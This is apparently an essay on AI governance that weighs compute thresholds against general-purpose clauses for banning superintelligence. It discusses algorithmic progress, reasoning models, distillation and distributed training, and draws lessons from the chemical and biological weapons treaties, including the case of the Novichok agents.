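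DeepSeek-R1 took about four times as much compute as a 10²⁴ run, and people already use it without catastrophe, so matching today's 10²⁴ run would not amount to building ASI. How long a limit works depends on D, the compute ASI would take with today's methods, and g, the factor by which better algorithms cut that compute each year. A limit of L stops preventing ASI after ln(D/L) / ln(g) years. For a limit of 10²⁴ and a D of 10²⁷, this gives 6.3 years if g is 3 and 3.9 years if g is 6. For a D of 10³⁰, it gives 12.6 and 7.7 years. Nobody knows D, so nobody can say how long a limit of 10²⁴ would last.

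The calculation also assumes that people working under the limit have the best methods. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) found that developers differ by up to 61-fold in the compute they need for a given capability. At a g of 3, a 61-fold gap equals nearly four years of progress. A small group that relies on published methods could therefore be years behind the dates in the table, and an efficient company could already be ahead of them.

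Assuming that every run starts from nothing may also make a compute limit look stricter than it is. MIRI's draft lets people keep models made before the agreement and train them further with up to 10²³ FLOP, so a developer could begin with a model that took 100 times the limit to build. Developers can also use old models to train new ones, which is called distillation. The Epoch AI essay gives the early example of DistilBERT, which kept 97% of a larger model's capabilities with about 3% of its training compute. Distillation helps a small model approach the abilities of the model it is trained from, but it does not by itself produce a model better than the best that exists.

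In all these cases the limit still covers the same runs as before, but the number has become too high. The September 2025 commenter was worried instead about a method that the list does not mention. A drafter can foresee that a number will become too high and schedule reductions without knowing what next year's algorithms will be. So the evidence on algorithmic progress gives only indirect support to the first premise of the commenter's argument, that nobody knows all the methods that could produce ASI. It is better evidence for the second, that builders have reasons to look for methods the list leaves out. Builders have been reducing the compute needed for training for years without any ban to evade, and a limit on compute would give them one more reason to do it.

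### Whether small runs gain as much as large ones

The table uses the same g for a small cluster as for a large data centre. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tested whether that is right. They took a small modern transformer and removed its improvements one at a time, including newer ways to normalise the numbers inside the network and adjust its parameters. Most improvements were worth less than a factor of two. Combined, the improvements, including the switch to the transformer, gave only a 7.9-fold gain over an LSTM, the main earlier design for language, compared with the 21.7-fold gain predicted by multiplying the separate gains.

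They then trained both designs at a range of sizes. The transformer's advantage grew with compute, from about 8-fold at a modest level of performance to 29-fold at a better one. They extrapolated this trend to the training budget of a typical notable model in 2023, well below the largest of that year, and estimated a total gain of about 3,360-fold since 2012, or 2.1-fold a year. The move to the transformer and a better balance between network size and the amount of data accounted for 88% of this gain, measured in logarithms. At small scale, they found a total gain of less than 100-fold.

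A compute limit would keep people from most of this benefit if it confined them to small runs, but the small runs in these experiments used around 10¹⁵ or 10¹⁶ FLOP. The 2023 budget in the extrapolation is 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, just above the monitoring threshold in MIRI's draft and far below the threshold for the ban. On these estimates, the large gains would therefore be available to someone training legally at 10²³ or 10²⁴ FLOP. The extrapolation is also long. The Epoch AI essay notes that none of the experiments went above 10¹⁸ FLOP, and that the study did not test better data or later-stage training.

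The finding matters more for improvements that nobody has made yet. If the next important algorithm helps only above 10²⁵ FLOP, people who obey a limit of 10²⁴ cannot benefit from it and may never notice that it works. Gundlach and colleagues conclude that limits on compute, including legal ones, could substantially slow algorithmic progress. A commenter on *Algorithmic Improvement Is Probably Faster Than Scaling Now* goes further, claiming that most past innovations would not have happened if computing had stayed as expensive as it was, because researchers could not have afforded the trial and error. On this view, a ban on large runs would lower g even if it did not mention algorithms.

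I don't expect that effect to protect a limit for decades, because researchers respond to scarcity. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* makes this point.

According to that 2026 paper, a lasting shortage of compute might lead developers to produce algorithms that make ever better use of small training runs, as university laboratories already do to some extent. Better data may also matter more than better algorithms. The Epoch AI essay suggests that data quality accounts for much of the measured progress, and notes that capabilities rose over the previous year without much growth in training compute. A limit on large runs does little to stop anyone from writing better training problems.

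### Lowering the limit every year

The obvious remedy is to divide the limit by g each year, so that a run at the limit always produces about the same capability. The Sanders–Casar bill provides for yearly adjustment, and MIRI's draft agreement lets its members change the thresholds. The limit is still a number, so developers can check a planned run against it and officials do not have to judge anyone's ideas. It may need lowering before it takes effect. The MIRI Technical Governance Team imagines its agreement starting one or two years after it was proposed. If g is between 3 and 6, a 10²⁴ FLOP run would by then match a run 3 to 36 times larger at the time of the proposal.

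Officials would have to choose a rate, and any error in it would compound each year. If they lower the limit threefold a year while g is 10, a training run at the limit after three years will use 37 times as much effective compute as they intended. If they overestimate g, they would outlaw harmless work. They could correct the rate as new models appear, but only after someone has trained those models.

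Eventually the limit falls low enough to affect ordinary computers. Starting from 10²⁴ FLOP, it falls to 10²² after 4.2 years at a g of 3, or 2.6 years at a g of 6. MIRI set its monitoring threshold at 10²² partly so that hobbyists would not cross it by accident. A good gaming card is perhaps a fifth as fast as an H100, so it can do about 2.5 × 10²¹ FLOP in a year at 40% utilisation. If memory were no obstacle and g stayed the same at that scale, a year of training on one such card could match today's 10²⁴ run after about 5.5 years of algorithmic progress at a g of 3, or 3.3 years at a g of 6.

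In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) accepts that compute limits must fall as training becomes more efficient. He thinks regulating compute would probably become infeasible if a single consumer chip could train a catastrophically dangerous model. Long before that, inspectors would have to find and watch many more small clusters. He classes algorithmic progress as almost impossible to reverse. Researchers would still know a published method after a government confiscated their chips.

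Lowering the limit is therefore worth doing, and a ban with no way to change the number would be badly drafted. Lowering it gains years if D is far above the limit and g is near 3, but much less time if either guess is wrong.

### Restricting the research that drives progress

The alternative is to reduce g. Barnett argues that governments would probably need some restrictions on AI research to restrain progress for more than a few months. Even imperfect restrictions could help. If g is 3, then after ten years a run at a fixed limit can match a run that used about 59,000 times as much compute at the start. If restrictions cut g to 1.5, the factor is about 58. That is still a large change, but officials could offset it by lowering a limit of 10²⁴ to about 2 × 10²² over the decade, still above the level at which MIRI's draft begins monitoring.

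MIRI would limit monitored runs to algorithms that existed before the agreement. The MIRI Technical Governance Team describes the result as two gambles. The first is that nobody can build ASI with 10²⁴ FLOP using the algorithms and data available when the agreement begins. The second is that illicit research will not make ASI possible with an unmonitored run of 10²² FLOP.

Research restrictions broad enough to hold g down will also stop some work on medical and scientific models, a drawback that lowering the compute limit does not have. Barnett would aim the restrictions at research that raises general capabilities, and sees some hope of enforcing them because relatively few people can advance the frontier. That advantage would largely disappear if AI systems could do the research themselves.

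## Checking a list against methods it does not name

In October 2023 President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, which told American companies to report to the government on any model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025) reports that no known model had crossed that threshold by the end of 2024. Epoch AI estimates that the first to cross it was xAI's Grok-3, released in February 2025. President Trump had rescinded the order the month before, so no known model ever had to be reported because of its training compute.

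Since 2023 developers have also changed how they build models, mostly in ways that the order did not mention. These changes give some idea of how quickly a list goes out of date. But nobody has built ASI, so a general ban on ASI would have applied to the models described below only if it also forbade steps towards ASI.

### Training models to reason

OpenAI used reinforcement learning to train o1, which it previewed in September 2024, to reason. The developer gives a model problems with answers that a computer can check, lets it write long chains of reasoning, and adjusts its parameters to make the successful chains more likely. The trained model checks its work and tries another approach when one fails. It also writes far more text for each question, so it uses more compute at inference.

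OpenAI reported that its earlier model GPT-4o solved 12% of the problems on the 2024 AIME, a hard mathematics exam for American school students, while o1 solved 74%. When o1 attempted each problem 64 times and gave its most common answer, the score rose to 83% without further training.

Before reasoning techniques, developers typically used about 100 times more compute for pre-training than for all the later stages, called post-training. According to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025), these techniques let developers reach the same performance with roughly a tenth of the pre-training compute. In its example, a developer who would have spent $200 million on pre-training and $2 million on post-training can get an equally good model by cutting pre-training to $20 million and still spending $2 million on post-training. The tenfold figure is rough because it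 is based on limited data and varies with the test.

Epoch AI thinks GPT-5, released in August 2025, probably took less compute in its final training run than GPT-4.5, which came out six months earlier. Every previous GPT model had used much more than the one before. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* puts the pre-training required by the old trend at 10²⁷ FLOP. GPT-5 was still better than GPT-4.5 at many useful tasks, including coding and search, so a regulator who ranked the two models by training compute would probably have put them in the wrong order.

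Still, Epoch AI thinks OpenAI probably used more computing in total to develop GPT-5 than GPT-4.5. Most of the work of developing a model goes into experiments, which a threshold for the final run does not count. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's spending on compute for research and development rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025. Its *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* estimates that the company's stock of chips grew from the equivalent of 103,000 H100s in 2023 to 1.7 million in 2025. A rule based on a company's research spending would therefore have covered GPT-5 easily, as would MIRI's proposed limit of 16 unmonitored chips.

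### Using more compute after training

The extra inference is a harder problem for a compute threshold, because it happens after the developer has finished counting training compute. Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, suggested as a rule of thumb that each tenfold increase in inference improves performance about as much as a fivefold increase in pre-training. His *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) gives the example of a model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP that uses 10,000 times its normal inference and performs like a model trained with 10²⁷. The first model would be just legal under MIRI's draft agreement, while the second would be at ten times California's threshold.

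Other estimates make the example look extreme. Pistillo and Villalobos report that on most tasks, using 100 to 1,000 times more inference compute than normal cuts the training compute needed by a factor of about 100, after which performance stops improving. On those figures, Ord's model would stop improving at the level of a 10²⁶ training run. The exceptions are mathematics and coding, where 100,000 to a million times more inference can replace 1,000 to 10,000 times more training, probably because a computer can pick out the right answer from many attempts. Ord accepts that current techniques reach plateaus but expects developers to keep raising them. He points out that OpenAI's o3 used 10,000 times as much compute as o1-mini, the company's smallest reasoning model.

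Ord also softened his conclusion. In the spring he wrote that inference scaling "threatens to break this entire approach" of training-compute thresholds. By October, in *Inference Scaling and AI Governance*, Ord (2025) thought inference scaling complicated the thresholds. He reasoned that models with a lot of training also gain from extra inference, so the most capable models will probably still be ones that used a great deal of compute. This is a good defence of a threshold meant to pick out the leading models for inspection, but a weaker defence of a ban, which has to keep every system, including those well behind the leader, below some level of danger.

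The cost of inference gives a ban some protection. A developer pays for training once but for inference on every question, so a model that needs 10,000 times the usual amount of inference is too expensive for ordinary customers. Someone who cares about only a few tasks might still pay. Ord gives the example of a person seeking help with chemical or biological weapons, who would not need to run the model at scale.

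Researchers disagree about how long the protection will last. In *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, Ord calculates from OpenAI's published results that matching the gain from 100 times more inference takes about 10,000 times more reinforcement learning. He concludes that most future gains from reasoning models will require longer and costlier answers. Epoch AI replies in *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) that this ratio rests on little data and that the cost of reaching any given capability falls fast. Both views suggest problems for a limit on training. If Ord is right, more of the compute that matters will go to inference, which such a limit does not count. If Epoch AI is right, capabilities that only rich users can afford today will soon be cheap.

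A drafter could also count the compute used for inference. But Ord notes that present laws regulate dangerous models, and this would mean regulating dangerous uses of them. The same model might be legal when it answers in a minute but illegal when it works on a problem for a week. The developer may not control how long the model runs, since anyone with a copy and enough chips can run it for longer.

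A general prohibition would cover a system that became superintelligent through extra inference, but deciding who had broken it and when would be just as difficult. Scher and colleagues would rather governments stopped development before a model with that potential exists. They argue that once one exists, governments must control inference as well as training, with more invasive measures. They concede that reasoning models, beginning with o1, may be an early sign that their agreement depends too heavily on large training runs.

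### Copying a stronger model

The Chinese company DeepSeek soon repeated o1's success. In January 2025 it released R1, a reasoning model whose parameters anyone could download. It also released six smaller models made by distillation, using about 800,000 training examples, most of them R1's own written reasoning.

Later that month, researchers at Stanford University and elsewhere published s1. They fine-tuned (further trained) a 32-billion-parameter model from the Chinese company Alibaba on 1,000 chosen questions, with reasoning written by one of Google's models. The training took 26 minutes on 16 H100 chips, and the resulting model outscored o1-preview on competition mathematics.

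The commenter in the September 2025 exchange put the cost of adding reasoning to an existing model at under $5,000. The final training of s1 cost less than $50 at ordinary rental prices. It used about 10¹⁹ FLOP, a thousandth of the level at which monitoring would begin under MIRI's draft, so no practical limit on new training could stop it.

The compute total is far higher if it includes the original model's training. Alibaba trained that model on up to 18 trillion tokens, which took about 3.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP. That is well over MIRI's limit for new training and about a third of the European threshold. If MIRI's ban had been in force early enough, Alibaba could not legally have built the model that the Stanford group improved. A ban that began after the model was available to download would not have stopped s1, because MIRI's draft lets people train old models further with up to 10²³ FLOP, some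 10,000 times what s1 needed.

The project made a small model better at a narrow range of problems that larger models could already solve. It would not have broken any sensible ban on ASI, but it matters to a ban because it shortens the time during which only a few groups would have a dangerous capability. Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* concludes that frontier capabilities are likely to be widely available in less than a year, through open models that run on a personal computer.

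Distillation could also help a developer go beyond the best existing model, if each round of copying follows a round of improvement. The developer gives a model extra inference compute to produce better answers, then trains a new model to give those answers without the extra compute. The new model becomes the starting point for the next round.

Google DeepMind used this process in 2017 for AlphaGo Zero, a program that plays the board game Go. Its neural network suggested promising moves, and a search program ran the network thousands of times to look further ahead. The developers then trained the network to predict what the search would choose, and repeated the cycle over millions of games. Within 72 hours the program won 100 games to nil against the version that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol. After 40 days the network could play at about the level of a human professional without the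 search.

Ord thinks a similar process might work for language models, but he wrote in October 2025 that the lack of any successful example "should give pause". Most tasks lack the exact rule for winning that Go has. If the process did work, its compute would count toward the European threshold, since the AI Act includes the generation of synthetic training data in its total. But Ord notes that the duties apply only once a company puts the model on the European market. The company could go through many rounds privately before anyone outside knew. A ban on development, such as the one in the Sanders–Casar bill, could apply before the model reached the market.

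### Training in more than one place

Chips working on the same training run normally exchange corrections after every small step, so developers put thousands of them in one building and join them with very fast cables. In November 2023, researchers at Google DeepMind published a method called DiLoCo, in which separate groups of chips do hundreds of steps on their own before sharing results. In their tests, the groups communicated 500 times less, and the model was about as good.

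A year later the start-up Prime Intellect used a version of this method to train INTELLECT-1, a model with 10 billion parameters, on a trillion tokens using machines on three continents. The training run took about 6 × 10²² FLOP. MIRI's draft would have required approval for it but would not have banned it.

Large companies also use more than one site, but they do it because they lack space, rather than to save on cables. *GPT 4.5*, a page of technical notes, quotes OpenAI's chief system architect, Amin Tootoonchian, explaining that the company changed its methods for that model because the compute it needed "was not available as part of one cluster". The biggest run with a public estimate, xAI's Grok 4, was still concentrated. xAI says it used Colossus, its cluster of 200,000 chips in Memphis, and Epoch AI puts the run at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, more than 8,000 times the size of INTELLECT-1.

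Training a model across several sites weakens rules about buildings, such as a moratorium on new data centres or a duty to inspect the largest ones. A compute threshold still applies, because a run uses the same number of operations wherever the chips are. A general prohibition would add nothing, because a developer who trains a forbidden model in five places has already broken the existing rule, and the difficulty for the authorities is finding out.

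### AI systems that do AI research

Coding agents are language models that write a program, run it, read the results and try again with little help. AI companies now use them to develop the next generation of models. Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* reports that OpenAI's researchers have recently been doubling their use of coding agents about every month, measured at the prices OpenAI charges outside customers.

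Heavier use of agents does not show that research is going faster. If people still choose the questions and experiments still have to wait for chips, agents could take over much of the work without speeding up research nearly as much.

A training threshold misses almost all AI research done by agents, since the agents use inference and many of their experiments are small. A ban on research covers this work in principle, because it applies no matter who or what does the research. To check compliance, MIRI's draft relies on interviews and whistleblowers, which Scher and colleagues think is practical because perhaps only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills. But if agents did most of the work, a project would employ fewer people who could report it.

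Drafters have already anticipated this method. Representative Casar targets AI that improves itself without human input, but a company could get around this by keeping a person in charge of every project while that person does less and less. A general ban on building ASI would be a useful addition because it would apply however the work was divided between people and AI. The prosecutor would still have to show that the research was heading towards ASI rather than a better product.

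### Approaches other than deep learning

Every model described so far uses a neural network, including AlphaGo Zero, which combines one with a conventional search program. Researchers have long tried other methods, with little success. In 1984 a group of American researchers began Cyc, a project to write down common-sense knowledge as logical rules, and after decades it had produced nothing close to a general intelligence.

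Neural networks were once an unfashionable approach to AI. In 2012 three researchers at the University of Toronto entered one, later called AlexNet, in a contest to identify the objects in photographs. It got 15% of the images wrong, compared with 26% for the best rival. They had trained it in under a week on two graphics cards made for video games. A ban written in 2010 to stop the most promising line of AI research would probably not have named neural networks.

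The same history partly supports the case for a compute limit. AlexNet used about 5 × 10¹⁷ FLOP, and Grok 4 used roughly a billion times more. The new approach started on cheap hardware, but it produced nothing like today's systems until companies had built enormous clusters. A limit of 10²⁴ FLOP would have allowed the discovery and prevented much of what followed.

If an alternative succeeded with far less compute, as Scher and colleagues fear, it would escape a compute threshold, a limit on chips and a list of restricted neural network research. A general prohibition would have its clearest advantage in this case because it alone would still apply, but officials would also have the least idea what to look for. There is no example yet to test any of this.

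### Repairing the list

Hernández and others who prefer precise rules can reply that these failures call for better drafting. Pistillo and Villalobos make the most detailed case for this. They examine four techniques that reduce the training compute a model needs and propose a threshold change for each. Their proposals address Executive Order 14110 and the EU's AI Act, which impose duties on developers, but a ban could use the same corrections.

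Pistillo and Villalobos begin with fine-tuning. It was unclear whether fine-tuning counted toward the executive order's threshold, so a developer might have trained a model to just below the threshold, then kept training it and called the rest fine-tuning. Counting all fine-tuning would be impractical, because one popular website alone hosted more than 80,000 modified versions of Meta's Llama models. Pistillo and Villalobos therefore looked for the smallest amount of further training that makes a clear difference. A model's error varies randomly by about 1%, so they required an improvement of 2%. Under a standard scaling law, that takes 14.4% more compute. They suggest counting fine-tuning once it exceeds 15% of the original training compute.

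That rule would have missed reasoning training. In Epoch AI's illustration, the developer spends $20 million on pre-training and $2 million on post-training. The post-training costs 10% as much as the pre-training, which is below the cut-off, but it replaces $180 million of pre-training. For s1, the share was about three millionths. Pistillo and Villalobos published their paper five months after OpenAI released o1-preview. They mention in a footnote that an earlier technique had produced large gains with between 0.1% and 1% of the original compute, but they treat such cases as exceptions.

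For distillation and similar ways of reusing a model, they suggest that a regulator could cover every model that learned from a teacher above the threshold. Or it could set the threshold ten times lower for models made this way, because reuse can cut the compute needed by a factor of about ten. That factor varies across the studies they cite. In one, the best distilled models needed 60% less compute, a factor of 2.5, and in another the factor was 50.

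Their third technique is model expansion, in which a developer adds new parameters to a trained model and continues training the larger one. This saves between 20% and 76% of the compute, so they would lower a threshold for expanded models from 10²⁶ to between 2 × 10²⁵ and 5 × 10²⁵.

For inference, the last method, they propose converting unusually heavy use into an equivalent amount of training. A model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP that uses 1,000 times its normal inference would count as a 10²⁶ FLOP model. This would catch some of the reasoning models that their fine-tuning rule misses. They doubt that regulators could enforce it for mathematics and coding, where heavy inference replaces the most training, because someone would have to monitor how people use each of the hundreds of models large enough to matter.

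Legislators have made repairs of this kind. California's law counts fine-tuning, New York's legislature named distillation in its bill of June 2025, and Ord notes that the European code of practice for the largest models requires developers to take inference into account. These changes all came within about a year of o1-preview. A year's delay does little harm when a law only requires companies to file reports, but it would matter much more for a ban if the first system to escape the ban could not be undone.

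Drafters in 2023 could have known about nearly all the techniques in this section, which is relevant to the premise that nobody knows all the methods that could produce ASI. Geoffrey Hinton and two colleagues described distillation in 2015. AlphaGo Zero combined extra inference with training in 2017. Villalobos co-wrote a study of how inference can replace training in July 2023, three months before the executive order. But nobody knew how much each technique would help, which drafters would have needed to know to set a threshold.

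The past three years are good evidence that drafters misjudge known methods, but weaker evidence about methods nobody has thought of, which no list could name. Pistillo and Villalobos do not claim that their own list is complete. They mention techniques they did not examine, and they say that the savings they use come from experiments designed for other purposes.

### Which thresholds recent models would have crossed

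Most of the leading models of 2025 and 2026 did not fall below the compute thresholds, so the case for general wording is weaker than it would be if they had. The table uses estimates from Scher and colleagues for the two smallest models and from Epoch AI for the rest. Epoch AI marks its figures for the two Claude models as speculative, and gives a range of 5 × 10²⁵ to 2 × 10²⁶ for Claude Opus 4.

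| Model | Released | Estimated training FLOP | Over 10²⁴ (MIRI's ban) | Over 10²⁵ (EU, Sanders–Casar) | Over 10²⁶ (California, New York) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | January 2025 | 4 × 10²⁴ | Yes | No | No |
| Grok-3 | February 2025 | above 10²⁶ | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | May 2025 | 5 × 10²⁵ | Yes | Yes | No |
| Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | 1.5 × 10²⁶ | Yes | Yes | Probably |
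| Grok 4 | July 2025 | 5 × 10²⁶ | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| gpt-oss-120B | August 2025 | 5 × 10²⁴ | Yes | No | No |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | no figure, probably below GPT-4.5 | Almost certainly | Probably | Unclear |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Fable 5.1, GPT-6 Astra | 2026 | no public estimate | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |

All the models with a numerical estimate would have exceeded MIRI's limit, including the reasoning models DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B. MIRI set the limit low enough to leave a margin for methods it had not measured, so it did not have to predict how much reasoning training would achieve. This is the best evidence in the section that a list can work without a general clause, but the limit would also have forbidden nearly every model people now find useful.

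The higher thresholds did worse. DeepSeek reported that R1 performed about as well as o1, then one of the strongest models available, yet R1's training compute would have been less than half the European threshold. At 10²⁶ FLOP, whether a model crossed the threshold depended as much on which company built it as on how good it was. Grok 4 was well above the threshold, although Ord saw no significant gain from the roughly 10²⁶ FLOP used in its post-training. GPT-5, which became a leading model when it was released, may have been below it.

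Reporting thresholds may nonetheless cover more of the leading models over time. Extrapolating from the trend, Epoch AI expects about 30 notable models above 10²⁶ FLOP by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. In 2025 it also predicted that GPT-6 would probably use more training compute than GPT-4.5, because post-training compute was growing fast enough to soon become a large part of the total. GPT-6 Astra came out in September 2026 and narrowly led the capability ranking in Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. Nobody outside OpenAI can check the prediction without an estimate of the model's compute.

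The table probably makes the thresholds look more effective than they would be under a ban, because the companies in it had little reason to stay below them. The laws impose paperwork and safety duties, which a company will usually accept if using more compute gives it a better model. Under a ban, the same company would have a strong reason to look for methods that need less compute. But it would also have fewer chips for the experiments that lead to such methods, and the history of GPT-5 suggests that these experiments take a lot of compute. It is unknown which effect would be stronger, since no government has yet forbidden a training run for being too large.

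## Writing a general prohibition: what weapons treaties show

The negotiators of the main weapons treaties had the same problem as someone drafting a ban on ASI. They wanted to forbid poisons, germs and missile defences that nobody had invented yet, and they wrote general clauses to cover them. The oldest of these clauses date from 1972, so there has been time to see how they apply to later inventions.

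### The Chemical Weapons Convention

The Chemical Weapons Convention took effect in 1997, and nearly every country has joined it. Members promise never to develop, produce, stockpile or use chemical weapons. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, or OPCW, carries out inspections and publishes the treaty's text.

Article II of the Chemical Weapons Convention treats every toxic chemical as a weapon "except where intended for purposes not prohibited under this Convention". It defines a toxic chemical as any chemical that can kill, temporarily disable or permanently harm people or animals through its action on living processes, "regardless of their origin or of their method of production". The definition names no specific substances. Lawyers call this approach the general-purpose criterion, because a chemical's legality depends on what its owner intends to do with it. For example,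 chlorine is legal when intended for water treatment but is a weapon when put in a barrel bomb. According to The Trench, a website on chemical and biological disarmament, the treaty uses this criterion so that it also covers chemicals that may be developed in the future.

In Article II, the drafters listed the permitted purposes: peaceful ones such as industry, farming and medicine; protection against chemical weapons; military uses that do not rely on toxicity; and law enforcement. If they forgot a purpose, the treaty forbids something harmless, whereas forgetting a poison in a list of banned ones would have allowed a weapon.

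Chemicals held for a permitted purpose must also be of types and quantities that fit that purpose. A laboratory needs very little nerve agent to test gas masks, so a government with tonnes of it cannot justify the stockpile as mask testing. Limiting quantities gives inspectors something they can measure, since they cannot observe intentions.

The treaty also has three lists of chemicals, called schedules. The Arms Control Association's *Updating the CWC* explains that Schedule 1 covers chemicals with mainly military uses, while the other two cover chemicals that also have considerable peaceful uses. Countries must declare certain activities with listed chemicals and accept inspections. The OPCW's *Annex on Chemicals* states that the schedules "do not constitute a definition of chemical weapons". Chlorine is on none of them, yet OPCW investigators have found that Syrian forces used it as a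 weapon.

Even the schedules cover some future inventions, because many entries describe a family of molecules. The entry that includes the nerve agent sarin covers every compound with the same core and any of a wide range of carbon chains attached, including many that nobody has ever made. An AI ban could define training methods by family in the same way. But the sarin entry covers variations only in the parts of the molecule that its drafters expected chemists to change.

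### How the Novichok agents escaped the list

Soviet chemists developed the nerve agents known as Novichoks during the Cold War. Kelle (2022) explains in *Adding Novichok Nerve Agents to the CWC Annex on Chemicals* that many of the structures attributed to them resemble sarin, but have a group containing nitrogen where the Chemical Weapons Convention's entry for sarin requires one built around oxygen. Because of this substitution, the entry did not cover them.

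Vil Mirzayanov, a chemist who had worked in the Soviet programme, published structures of Novichok agents in 2008. Before a treaty review in 2013, the OPCW's scientific advisers reported that they had "insufficient information" to comment on whether Novichoks existed. They correctly emphasised that the treaty's definition would cover any chemical that someone might use as a weapon, but they did not recommend any change to the schedules, and the agents stayed off the list.

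On 4 March 2018, someone poisoned Sergei Skripal, a former Russian spy, and his daughter in the English city of Salisbury. The same chemical, a Novichok, killed a woman in nearby Amesbury that summer. Britain blamed Russia, which denied it. Laboratories working for the OPCW confirmed the structure that British scientists had identified, and the chemical was not on any of the treaty's schedules, which list specific chemicals. Novichoks already met the treaty's definition of a chemical weapon, as POST, the British Parliament's science office, noted before the schedules changed.

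The missing entry therefore did not make it legal to produce, keep or use a Novichok as a weapon. Articles III and IV, which NTI's *CWC Text Excerpts* reproduces, require a country to declare and destroy all its chemical weapons, and the definition of those weapons does not depend on the schedules. Britain took the same view in March 2018, when it accused Russia of failing for many years to declare programmes that began in the 1970s. *Novichok Used in Russia, OPCW Finds* (Masterson, 2020) suggests that countries did not have to declare and destroy unlisted agents, but the treaty does not support this.

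The gap did allow a government to make a little Novichok for a lawful purpose, such as testing protective equipment, without declaring it. The OPCW's *Guidance for States Parties on Article VI Declaration Obligations and Inspections* (2020) sets out what a country must do now that the agents are on Schedule 1: describe the laboratory, report each year what it has made and plans to make, report transfers to other countries, and admit inspectors. Before the listing, a government caught with a small stock could say that it was for defensive research, and inspectors had no earlier declaration to check this against. The OPCW's laboratory database also had no reference data on these chemicals until after they were listed.

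Adding them took more than two years. The United States, Canada and the Netherlands made a joint proposal in October 2018, and Russia made its own the following month. The OPCW's Executive Council accepted the joint proposal and rejected Russia's, largely because one of its five parts did not meet the criteria for listing. Under the treaty, a single objection within 90 days sends such a decision to the full conference of members. Russia objected to the acceptance, and Burundi objected to the rejection. The conference adopted the joint proposal and a modified Russian one on 27 November 2019, and the new entries took effect on 7 June 2020.

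The country accused of the attack had therefore helped to decide what went on the list. An AI treaty led by the United States and China, as MIRI proposes, would give similar influence to the countries most likely to discover a valuable new method. Without a general clause, either country could keep its method legal by delaying the amendment to ban it.

On 20 August 2020, less than eleven weeks after the new entries took effect, the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny fell ill on a flight. The OPCW found that he had been poisoned with a chemical similar to the newly listed Novichoks but not on the list. Gregory Koblentz, an American specialist in biodefence, thought it was an agent called A-262, which combines features of two listed chemicals. As Masterson recounts, Koblentz had written in September 2019 that an extra nitrogen atom would keep A-262 and similar compounds off the list.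 The OPCW's members adopted the amendments two months later without closing the gap he had identified.

Navalny survived his 2020 poisoning but died in a Russian prison in February 2024. Two years later, according to Infobae's *Alemania, Francia y Reino Unido acusan a Rusia de asesinar al líder* (2026), five European governments announced that their scientists had found epibatidine, a poison from an Ecuadorian frog, in samples from his body. They accused Russia of breaking both the chemical and the biological weapons treaties. Epibatidine is not on the chemical weapons treaty's schedules, which list only two toxins, ricin and saxitoxin.

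The Insider's *Россия направила в ОЗХО ноту, в которой отвергает обвинения* reports that Russia's ambassador to the OPCW rejected the accusation and argued that the OPCW could not discuss toxins because they come under the biological treaty. That argument is weak because Article II of the Chemical Weapons Convention covers toxic chemicals of any origin, and the two toxins on Schedule 1 show that the drafters meant to include natural poisons.

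In each of these cases, the general clause made the poison a forbidden weapon even though it was not on the list. If the accusations against Russia are right, the clause did not deter the people responsible.

### A biological ban with no list

The Biological Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1972 and took effect in 1975, relies entirely on general wording. Article I, quoted on the UN disarmament office (UNODA) page *Biological Weapons Convention*, covers "microbial or other biological agents, or toxins whatever their origin or method of production". Members may not develop, produce, stockpile or otherwise acquire them in types and quantities that have no peaceful or protective justification.

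Genetic engineering hardly existed when the treaty opened for signature. In 1973 Stanley Cohen and Herbert Boyer showed that they could put foreign genes into bacteria and have the bacteria copy them. In 2002 researchers in New York State announced that they had used the published genetic sequence of poliovirus to build a working virus from made-to-order pieces of DNA. CRISPR, a much easier way to edit genes, followed a decade later. The treaty's members did not have to amend Article I to cover any of these advances.

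The treaty's wording covered these techniques because the method of production is not part of the offence. Proving a violation would require showing that something was a biological agent or toxin and that its type or quantity had no peaceful justification. A poliovirus assembled from chemicals causes the same disease as one taken from a patient, so the same test applies to both. *The Biological Weapons Convention*, an overview by the International Committee of the Red Cross, applies the same reasoning to toxins, which the treaty covers whether an organism or a chemist made them.

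Members have also confirmed this reading at review conferences, which they hold about every five years. In 1986 they agreed that the treaty applies to both natural and artificially created agents, and in 1996 they mentioned genetic engineering and genome studies. These statements do not change the text, but they make it harder for a country to argue that a technique falls outside the treaty. Members of an AI treaty could do the same whenever a new method appeared, which would be much quicker than amending the treaty.

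The words "whatever their origin or method of production" could easily be used in a ban on superintelligence. But biologists generally agree on what a microbe or a toxin is, and AI researchers have no comparable agreement about superintelligence. The phrase would prevent arguments about how someone built a banned system, but it would not help anyone decide whether a system is superintelligent.

The biological treaty also has no inspectorate, and the Soviet Union ran a large secret weapons programme while it was a member. Even when the facts are known, countries can disagree about what the exception for protection allows. In the late 1990s a contractor working for the CIA built and tested a copy of a Soviet bomblet designed to spread germs. American officials said they needed to understand the threat, but some arms control specialists thought the project broke the treaty. An AI company could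 similarly claim that it had built a dangerous model to learn how to control such systems.

### Iraq's obsolete method

An old method can also go unnoticed if everybody has stopped watching for it. To make a uranium bomb, engineers must separate uranium-235 from the heavier and much more common uranium-238. In electromagnetic separation, they give uranium atoms an electric charge and send them through a magnetic field in a vacuum chamber. The lighter atoms curve more sharply, so the engineers can collect them separately. The United States used this process to make uranium for the Hiroshima bomb, then gave it up for weapons production because other methods were cheaper. It later made much of the technology public.

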